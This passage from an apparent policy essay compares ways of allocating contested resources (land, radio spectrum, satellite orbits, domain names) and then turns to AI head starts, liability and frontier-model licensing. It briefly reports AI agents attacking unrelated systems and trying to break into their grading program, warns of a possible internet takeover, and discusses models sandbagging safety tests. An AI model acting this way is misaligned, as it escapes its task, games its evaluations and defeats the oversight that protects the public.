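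However, the government may have wanted the speed. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026) argues that homesteading brought millions of people quickly into chosen areas and established American control there without military force. If so, some of the apparent waste served a purpose for the government. Rapid settlement did not benefit the people who had held the land before, and neither a race nor a fair draw among settlers dealt with their claims. By 1906 the government also wanted payment, and it sold the last large area, about 500,000 acres, by sealed bids.

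### Radio: 67 years from hearings to auctions

Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same area can drown each other out. In the early 1920s, the US Department of Commerce mostly dealt with this by protecting whichever station had used a frequency first. In July 1926, after the attorney general advised that the law gave the department too little power, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover announced that he would stop enforcing the rule. New stations opened, and existing ones moved to other frequencies or raised their power. The resulting interference lasted about seven months, until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927.

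Supporters of the Act took the interference as proof that radio needed close government control. Hazlett disagrees, because first come, first served had worked fairly well until Hoover stopped enforcing it, and courts had then begun to enforce it themselves. An Illinois court, for example, ordered a rival station to stop interfering with the signal of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station. The episode is better evidence that a rule needs an enforcer than that first come, first served cannot work.

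Under the 1927 Act, a commission compared applicants at hearings and gave each licence free of charge to whoever would best serve the "public interest". The winner could often sell the station later, with its licence, at a price that reflected the value of the frequency.

The public interest was a vague standard, so the commissioners had a great deal of discretion. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) describes how Lyndon Johnson, then a congressman, befriended the FCC's chairman and staff and used the commission's decisions to get his wife broadcasting stations for less than they were worth. Stations that depended on officials' goodwill also had reason to avoid programmes those officials disliked. Hazlett believes established broadcasters put up with this because the system also kept out new competitors.

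Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning frequencies in 1951, and the economist Ronald Coase made the full case in 1959. Coase argued that frequencies are scarce in the same way as land, labour and capital, which are allocated by price. The government could define what each licence holder could do, to limit interference, and then let people buy and sell the licences. He saw who should hold a licence as a separate question from how much interference it should permit. When Coase explained this to the FCC, a commissioner asked, "is this all a big joke?" The FCC's own licences already defined rights to radio waves, and stations were changing hands along with their licences, but critics claimed that nobody could define rights to something so hard to control.

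Hearings became impractical for mobile phones because the FCC had more than 1,400 cellular licences to award, two in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the first 30 markets. According to an FCC analysis, local telephone companies in those markets often avoided a contest by settling among themselves and filing a single application. Congress refused to allow auctions but allowed lotteries, and the FCC used them to award the remaining cellular licences from 1984 to 1989.

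The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, roughly 280 for each licence. To keep out speculators, it required every applicant to show that it had the money and technical ability to run a phone network. But firms known as application mills sold the necessary engineering and financial papers to anyone who wanted to enter, so the requirement did little to keep speculators out and made each entry much more expensive. Hazlett estimates the total waste at $500 million to $1 billion, or about $1,250 to $2,500 per application. The winners received several times that amount, which could have gone to the Treasury.

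Congress authorised auctions in 1993. Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist who had promoted them for years, recalls in the Technology Policy Institute's *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions* that the economic arguments may have helped, but the government's need for money was decisive. The first auction, of ten national paging licences, opened on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million in five days. It ran for 47 rounds, so bidders could see how prices were moving before they bid again.

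By the end of 2008, the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion for 27,484 licences. A later sale of frequencies known as the C-band drew $81 billion in bids, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions Spectrum Series* (2024). Hazlett and colleagues estimate that auctions had spared the United States about $17 billion in economic losses by the time they wrote. That estimate relies on a rule of thumb, so it is weaker evidence for auctions than the disappearance of the application mills.

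Kwerel and Strack argue that the winners' bids do not raise prices for customers, though many people expected the winners to pass on the cost. They reason that a company charges what its market will bear, whatever it paid for its licence, just as a landlord who inherited a flat charges about the same rent as one who bought it. They found that cellular companies that had received licences free charged no less than those that had bought them.

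Auctions have gone wrong in other ways. In 1996 the FCC auctioned a group of mobile licences, the C block, to small businesses on generous credit. A bidder who pays later can bid high, keep the licence if its value rises and default if it falls. Several winners declared bankruptcy, and the FCC relaxed the payment terms to prevent more defaults. Bidders can also collude. On the nineteenth-century frontier, settlers formed claim clubs whose members agreed not to bid against each other and drove outsiders away from public land sales. *Change in Private Property Institutions* describes the clubs as a deliberate effort to undermine competitive auctions.

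A government can also give too much weight to a high price. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* warns that a policy may raise bids by making licences scarce. Suppose a single phone licence would sell for 100, because its owner would have no competitors, while three licences would sell for 20 each. Selling one raises 40 more than selling three, but customers may lose far more than that through higher prices and poorer service.

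### Satellites: first come with a deadline

Kwerel and Strack note that American law exempts licences for international satellite services from auction. A satellite can serve dozens of countries, and if each auctioned access separately, the last few to sell could demand almost any price. Governments instead coordinate through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that keeps the international register of satellite frequencies and orbits.

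A satellite operator asks a national government to file its plans with the ITU. The filing date generally determines priority, so later applicants must coordinate with earlier ones to avoid interfering with their signals. Filing costs very little compared with a satellite network, which encourages speculative filings. In the late 1980s, Tonga, which had no satellites of its own, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. It eventually secured about six and offered to lease them to others.

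The ITU's main defence is a deadline of seven years from filing for an operator to begin using its frequencies. An operator can meet it by keeping one satellite in the right orbit for 90 days. Alone, that would be a very weak test for a large constellation, a network of many satellites in lower orbits, so in 2019 governments agreed on further milestones for the main commercial frequency bands. The table applies them to a filing made at the end of December 2025 for 96,714 satellites.

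| Years after filing | Satellites required | In this example | If the operator falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 by the end of 2032 | It loses the filing |
| 9 | 10% | 9,672 by the end of 2034 | The filing shrinks to ten times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 50% | 48,357 by the end of 2037 | The filing shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| 14 | 100% | 96,714 by the end of 2039 | The filing shrinks to the number in orbit |

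If the operator had only 2,000 satellites in orbit at the end of 2034, its claim would fall to 20,000. It would lose most of a claim it could not use, but only after holding priority for nine years.

The size of the example is realistic. A 2021 filing through Rwanda covered about 327,000 satellites. In December 2025, Chinese organisations filed for about 200,000, including two constellations of 96,714 each. A month later, when only about 14,000 working satellites were in orbit, the American company SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites to work as data centres in orbit.

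These numbers are poor forecasts of how many satellites companies will launch. Companies have little to lose by asking for too many, which lets them decide later how many to launch without risking a place at the back of the queue if they need more. Large filings can still burden others, who have to plan around networks that may never exist.

Stricter deadlines would remove empty claims sooner, but they would also encourage operators to launch satellites before they were ready or in demand. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its deadlines, which require operators to deploy half of a constellation within six years of approval and all of it within nine. SpaceX argued that the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding frequencies, and that its satellites would not prevent others from using the same frequencies.

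The ITU also uses equal quotas. Countries without space programmes objected that "first come, first served" would leave the best geostationary positions to already rich countries. In 1988 governments agreed on a plan that reserves at least one position, with certain frequencies, for every country. The plan protects latecomers from being shut out, but many countries have never used their share, and other countries may find it hard to use the reserved frequencies while they sit unused.

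None of these rules was designed to prevent collisions. Priority at the ITU protects a network's radio signals, but two operators with coordinated frequencies can still fill the same region of space with satellites. A collision there would scatter debris that endangers everyone else's satellites.

### Matching the rule to the loss

An auction is usually best if the main loss is wasted effort and the body can define what it is offering. A lottery can work where selling access would be unfair or politically impossible, if entering takes real users little money or effort and the body limits who may enter or resell.

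A first-come rule is more useful when nobody yet knows what a newly opened resource offers. Hazlett supports auctions but thinks they would not have been the best way to assign frequencies in the early 1920s, when broadcasters were still discovering what radio was good for. Under a first-come rule, requiring claimants to use what they claim can discourage hoarding, as long as the deadline does not force them to build too soon.

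When use causes crowding or depletion, the body in charge needs to limit the total before choosing among claimants. Auctioning fishing permits will not prevent overfishing if the government sells too many. Once the total is fixed, tradable quotas remove the reason to hurry, as they did for halibut. The body can sell the quotas, share them equally or award them for past use. Awarding them for past use is often the easiest method to get accepted, but people who expect it have a reason to use more beforehand.

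A hearing makes sense when there are few claimants and their competence matters more than their profits. Trusted access to AI models is a choice of this kind, because it gives early or fuller use only to vetted users. The US government's selection of early users for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 was another. The criteria need to be specific enough for a rejected applicant to check the decision against them, or applicants will win through connections.

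Allocation rules reduce shared hazard less than they reduce any other loss. Suppose two companies bid for a permit to run a new kind of reactor. The careful company expects a profit of 80 and would not harm its neighbours. The careless one expects a profit of 100 because it spends less on safety, but it might cause accidents, at an expected cost to the neighbours of 50. An auction gives the permit to the careless company, although its reactor is worth only 50 to society, compared with 80 for the other.

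The result changes if the winner must pay for the expected harm. The careless company can then afford to bid only 50, so the careful one wins. A safety requirement that cost the careless company more than 20 would also change the winner, and might reduce the danger. Kwerel and Strack point out that a government can attach the same terms to a licence whether it awards the licence by auction, hearing or lottery, so it can still set safety conditions if it chooses an auction.

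Making the winner liable for accidents works less well if it could not pay for a large one. A winner that has borrowed heavily to make its bid is especially likely to take risks, because its owners keep the gains if all goes well, while its lenders and neighbours bear most of the loss if it does not. For a serious hazard, the body therefore has to check safety before it lets anyone bid, and it has to keep the power to withdraw the permit afterwards.

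## Protecting people who are not in the race

A rule can choose fairly among racers and still leave everyone else unprotected, as Oklahoma's land lottery did. People outside the race need protection suited to the particular ways it could hurt them.

| Who | What a race can do to them | One way to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| People already there | Newcomers take their land, name or livelihood | Settle their claims before the race opens |
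| People exposed to misuse | Criminals or hostile states use the new technology against them | Give defenders a head start |
| Users | Something they rely on stops being safe | Allow time for repairs before publishing the details |
| Latecomers | The first to arrive keep all the gains | Share the winners' profits |
| Other bystanders | An accident injures them | Make racers pay for harm and carry insurance |

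### California's gold rush

In January 1848 a carpenter found gold at a sawmill in the homeland of the Nisenan people. About 150,000 Native people then lived in California, roughly half as many as before Spanish colonists arrived in 1769. By 1870 about 30,000 were left.

Newcomers brought diseases, took over land where Native families gathered food, and filled salmon streams with mining waste. They also killed thousands of people. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley put the number killed between 1846 and 1873 at roughly 9,500 to 16,000. The state paid for militia attacks on Native communities, and the federal government later reimbursed it for much of the cost. Records of the deaths are sparse, so historians still disagree about how much of the decline in the Native population came from killing and how much from disease and hunger.

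The state legislature's 1850 Act for the Government and Protection of Indians let white residents obtain custody of Native children and keep whatever the children earned. A justice of the peace could declare a Native adult a vagrant and hire that person out to the highest bidder for up to four months. The act gave Native people some protections, such as permission to stay in their villages. But no court could convict a white man on a Native witness's word, so Native people had almost no way to enforce these protections.

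Federal officials negotiated 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have reserved more than seven million acres for Native people. The US Senate refused to ratify them and kept them secret until 1905.

Foreign miners were in the race but had no vote on its rules. In 1850 the California legislature charged them $20 a month for permission to mine. Thousands of Mexicans and Chileans left, shopkeepers lost customers, and the legislature repealed the tax within a year. A new tax in 1852 started at $3 a month and fell mainly on Chinese miners, who had paid about $5 million by 1870.

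California's non-Native population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852. Soon most eligible voters and jurors were newcomers with an interest in the land. The mining camps' own rules protected miners only from each other. Recognising Native claims would have been easier before the rush, though someone would still have had to enforce them against the miners.

### Trademark owners and new domain names

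Trademark owners have had much better protection in rushes for internet domain names, where far less was at stake. A domain name normally goes to whoever registers it first. In the 1990s, speculators registered well-known company names to sell them to the companies. To prevent this, most new domain endings, such as .info or .eu, open with a sunrise period, when trademark owners can register matching names before the public.

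Early sunrise periods were easy to abuse. The operator of .info accepted about 50,000 sunrise registrations in 2001 without checking that the trademarks existed, and then had to challenge more than 10,000 of them. The operator of .eu required proof, but some applicants obtained real trademarks on ordinary words. One company registered "&R&E&I&F&E&N&", the German word for tyres with ampersands added, as a Swedish trademark. The rules allowed it to leave out the symbols, so it got reifen.eu. In 2010 the European Union's highest court ruled that such tactics could count as bad faith.

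Since 2013, the organisation that coordinates domain names has required a sunrise period of at least 30 days for most new domain endings, during which trademark owners can register names before the general public. Owners must first prove their rights to a central clearinghouse, which makes false claims harder, but they have to pay about $150 a year for each trademark they want to protect.

Some trademark owners have paid for names they never wanted to use. The .xxx ending, meant for pornography, drew nearly 80,000 sunrise applications in 2011, many from companies that only wanted to keep their names off it. In 2015 the operator of .sucks charged trademark owners about $2,500 a year for a name, ten times its suggested ordinary price. Most sunrise periods since 2013 have drawn no more than a few hundred registrations. Either few owners feared abuse, or buying the same name in hundreds of endings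 cost too much.

A priority period works best when a reliable register already records who owns what. It does not help a shop that has never registered its name as a trademark. Native Californians had no title documents that American officials would accept, so someone would have had to establish their rights before a priority period could help them.

### A head start for defenders

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities can help people repair or exploit them. The model's developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use it before potential attackers can.

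Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. The company gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model (Quartz, 2026).

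Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, explains that no AI company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company said it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

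Anthropic later let security teams apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The models it sells to the general public block most cybersecurity work. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

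The defenders' lead may not last long. In August, more than 100 companies, including both laboratories, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some open-weight models were catching up with frontier models in cybersecurity tests, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI.

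### From finding flaws to fixing them

A head start helps only if defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to check it and tell the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it.

Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

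Progress has been slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned many open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
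|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, while the number still unpatched tripled. Some of the unpatched reports are probably mistaken, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. The dashboard does not show how many users have installed the patches.

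Checking possible flaws is the main bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of those found over the previous year and confirmed 94 percent as real. At that pace, the firms would need about five more years to review the rest. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that offers maintainers free scans, which could shorten the queue but leave maintainers with more of the checking.

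VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the project. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September. It also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes than Anthropic because it used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the dashboard total at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 over the same two months. Neither count includes repairs that partners made to their own private software, so the complaint that fixes have almost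 stopped is weak.

VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a group of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that VulnCheck could examine, Stenberg had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

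VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because they would have repaired the flaws first. A better test would compare attacks on similar software whose defenders did and did not have early access.

In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough. The results so far suggest that early access helps most when an organisation controls its own code and has people to repair it. Volunteer maintainers need money and staff to use a head start well.

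### Time for users to repair or switch

Users can be at risk as soon as the details of a flaw become public, so researchers usually tell the maintainers privately and publish later, typically after 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the delay to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic chose the shorter periods, which begin in 2027, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

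A shorter delay pushes maintainers to fix flaws sooner, but it can expose users if the patch is late. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, so 30 days would often be enough for a single flaw. It may not be enough for a maintainer with dozens of reports, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Weaknesses in cryptography can take much longer to repair. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. If one of those problems proves easier than expected, every system that depends on it has to switch to another method.

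On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

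The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as strong evidence that no sudden collapse was coming. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to these methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and to finish switching their critical systems before then.

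Withholding the details gives other organisations time to switch, but nobody knows how much time. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so another developer could find one and not disclose it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need up to seven months to switch, and a hospital with old equipment and few engineers may need much longer. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied and may be able to decrypt later.

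At least the switch to post-quantum cryptography had already begun. In July, after earlier AI findings in the field, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding cryptographic weaknesses.

Telling one government first is also risky, because its intelligence agencies could use the weaknesses against others who have not yet switched. The US government's public call on 2 December for a faster switch is evidence that it wanted the weaknesses repaired, but does not rule out that its agencies also used them.

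### Who gets the head start

The main objection to a protected head start is that it also enriches the organisations that receive it. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. They could use the model to find flaws while smaller competitors could not, and might win customers as a result. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, could also benefit, because organisations that build their security work around its models may later buy more from it.

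There is a good case for helping large companies first, since a repair to widely used software can protect billions of people, but this does not justify keeping others out for longer than safety requires. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the best tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations it had chosen by then.

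RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to vet users, but asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. It also warns that countries outside the United States may lose access suddenly, as happened in June under US export controls. Some may then turn to open-weight models, whose developers have much less control over misuse.

RUSI worries more about capture than about the commercial advantage. Without shared standards, each AI company negotiates access with governments on its own, so a government can more easily pressure it. Giving officials early access may also help a company win public contracts. RUSI proposes common standards for who receives access, when and on what terms.

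Published criteria and an independent appeal would make favouritism easier to detect. Setting an end date for each period of exclusive access, with an extension only if the developer could show that wider access was still unsafe, would limit the commercial advantage. Anthropic has adopted some safeguards of this kind, though it still decides who gets access to the product it sells. It limited Glasswing's first partners to defensive work, promised to share what it learned, and later opened applications to more security teams.

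### Sharing the winners' profits

People who don't get early access to a technology may also miss most of the profits. For AI, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in a 2020 report. A company that signs it promises, before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. International rules for seabed minerals use a related idea.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, and a company pledges to give away none of its profits below 0.1 percent of that output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent. It would give away $0.8 billion if it earned $200 billion in a year, and about $251 billion if it earned $2.4 trillion.

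Signing early is cheap because each company is unlikely to earn that much. Signing may also make the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they mind losing more, and a share of the winner's profits makes them mind losing less.

However, the company would have to keep its promise at a time when doing so has become very expensive and it may be powerful enough to resist. It could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or persuade the beneficiaries to accept new terms. Terms can change before the money arrives, as they did at OpenAI. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of its shares. Those shares may be worth more or less than the original promise, but the public had no vote on the exchange.

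A windfall clause also pays nothing if an accident happens before the company becomes rich, so people exposed to accidents need a different kind of protection.

### Making racers pay for accidents

Liability means that whoever causes harm must pay for it. Suppose a company can develop a product quickly and earn 100, or carefully and earn 70. The chance of an accident that costs outsiders 500 is 10 percent with the fast method and 1 percent with the careful one.

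| The company's expected profit | Fast | Careful | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 100 | 70 | Fast |
| Full liability | 50 | 65 | Careful |
| Liability, but it can pay only 200 | 80 | 68 | Fast |
| Full insurance, with a price based on its risk | 50 | 65 | Careful |
| Full insurance, at a fixed price of 50 | 50 | 20 | Fast |

With full liability, the fast method has an expected liability cost of 50 (10 percent of 500) and the careful method a cost of 5, so the careful method is more profitable. If the company can pay only 200 before it goes bankrupt, those costs fall to 20 and 2, and the fast method is again more profitable. In this example, liability encourages care only if the company can pay at least about 333.

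Compulsory insurance can solve this problem, because the insurer has the money that the company lacks. But the insurer must inspect companies so that it can charge careful ones less. If it charges everyone 50, victims receive compensation but companies have no reason to be careful.

Insurance also has limits. Owners of American nuclear power plants must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion. Japan's government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost well over $100 billion. If damage from an American accident exceeded the combined coverage, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

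The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make an AI company pay extra damages after a smaller accident if its conduct also risked a disaster too large for anyone to insure. The extra damages would encourage care while the company could still pay. This would work only if smaller accidents came first and a court could judge how likely the larger disaster had been. If the disaster came first, neither a court nor an insurer could repair the harm, so an ordering body would have to prevent the disaster before the company went ahead.

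## Writing licence conditions and limits on speed

A licence lets an ordering body check for danger before a company goes ahead, in cases where damages and insurance would come too late. Whoever writes the licence has to decide which activities need permission, what an applicant must show, who checks it, and what happens after a refusal. A limit on speed also holds back companies that have passed every test so far, to give safety research time to catch up.

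In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that governments treat frontier models much like aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the same month, also calls for compulsory testing but would let the developer decide whether to release a model. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took Amodei's side on this point. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release among ten gaps in British rules on AI safety.

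### What needs permission

A licensing rule must specify when a licence is required. Amodei would test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Compute is easy to count, and a company knows before training starts whether it will exceed the threshold. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as capable as one at that threshold would need only about 10^25 calculations two years later, and the law would not apply to it.

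OpenAI would instead test the most capable systems. Capability tracks the danger more closely than compute does, but someone has to measure a model's abilities to find out whether the rule covers it. The two triggers can work together if a model that crosses a compute threshold gets a short test, which decides whether it needs a full one.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, also proposes a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can do more than 10^17 calculations per second, which takes only about a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023. Running continuously at that speed, a data centre would need about 32 years to reach 10^26 calculations. The rule would therefore cover many operators who could never train a frontier model alone, but it would make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small sites.

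Frequent model updates create another difficulty. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. A threshold that compares each version only with the previous one would allow a large change in small steps. If only improvements of more than 5 percent required a new test, a developer could release ten versions, each 4 percent better than the last, and end up with an untested model about 48 percent better than the tested one. Measuring the change since the last tested version prevents this.

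### Training, internal use or release

Amodei's June proposal would give the government power over a model's deployment, and OpenAI's evaluation would come before public release. But a model can do harm before it is deployed or released. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading their performance. Amodei wrote in September that the damage was minimal, but that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet.

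The incident changed what legislators asked for. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted to add rules on containing models to a bill then before the House of Representatives. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among the ten gaps it identified. OpenAI's plan covers internal use separately. Outside specialists would periodically assess it, along with how much AI was speeding up the development of its successors.

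Earlier control has two drawbacks. Before training there is no model to test, so the ordering body has to rely on the developer's forecast of what the model will be able to do. Inspectors who see unfinished models also see trade secrets. A licence can allow for this by setting stricter requirements at each stage. Before training, a developer might have to show only that its computers are secure and that it has a plan for stopping. It would then need test results before its staff could use the model widely, and stronger evidence before release.

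### Evidence and the people who check it

The developer knows most about a model, so any licence depends partly on what the developer discloses. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A licence should therefore specify what a developer must disclose, including failed tests and abandoned safeguards.

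Applicants also learn to pass tests without meeting the standard being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A developer might similarly train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, suggests two checks. Evaluators can give the model some extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and they can search the developer's records for signs that it trained the model to fail.

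Amodei would accept either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mixes the two by letting manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. But it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which FAA officials approved without fully understanding the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

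Private testers have a reason to please whoever pays them. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. A two-year experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement, though it would have fewer qualified testers to choose from.

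Testers also need the right to report what they find. On 30 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee of senior MPs, told Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redaction protects security, but the ordering body should receive the complete findings even if the public does not.

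### What counts as safe enough

The committee's first gap is the lack of a definition of acceptable harm. Without one, a regulator has about as much discretion as the American radio commissioners who awarded licences in the "public interest". Amodei would limit the government's blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. This limit would keep officials from blocking a model because they dislike its political answers, but it would also leave them unable to act if a fifth danger appeared.

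Even with a clear standard, some test results will be wrong. If 10 out of 200 models are dangerous, and a test fails 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones, it will stop 27 models, 19 of them safe, and let two dangerous ones through. A stricter pass mark would catch more dangerous models but also stop more safe ones. The right balance depends on the possible harm. A licensing body can accept many false alarms about biological weapons, but far fewer about faults that a developer could repair after release.

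### Deadlines, appeals and withdrawal

OpenAI proposes that Congress set a time limit for evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could not block a release under this plan, so if it missed the deadline, the public would lose only the findings. The same clause would do more damage if an agency could refuse a licence, because Congress could weaken the licence by cutting the agency's budget, and developers could overload the agency by submitting many models at once.

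If silence meant refusal, officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely without giving a reason. A compromise is to start the time limit only when the application is complete, allow one extension for a stated reason, and let vetted users use the model in the meantime.

A tight deadline can also lead to worse decisions. In 1992 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration target dates for its reviews of new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the agency approved shortly before the deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, although agency staff disputed some of the data.

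A company that has lost its case needs a fast appeal, because a few months' delay can lose it the prize. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Written reasons and a second test by different evaluators would provide some of that protection. The model should stay off the market during the appeal. Otherwise, a developer could keep selling a dangerous product by prolonging the case.

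Withdrawing permission for an online service is technically easy, but hospitals and banks may have come to depend on the model. A licence can require the developer to keep an older, approved model ready as a substitute. An open-weight release cannot be reversed, so the committee asks for stronger safeguards beforehand. One such safeguard would be a waiting period in which the developer offers the model only as a service, then publishes the weights afterwards if nothing serious has gone wrong.

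### The bills before Congress

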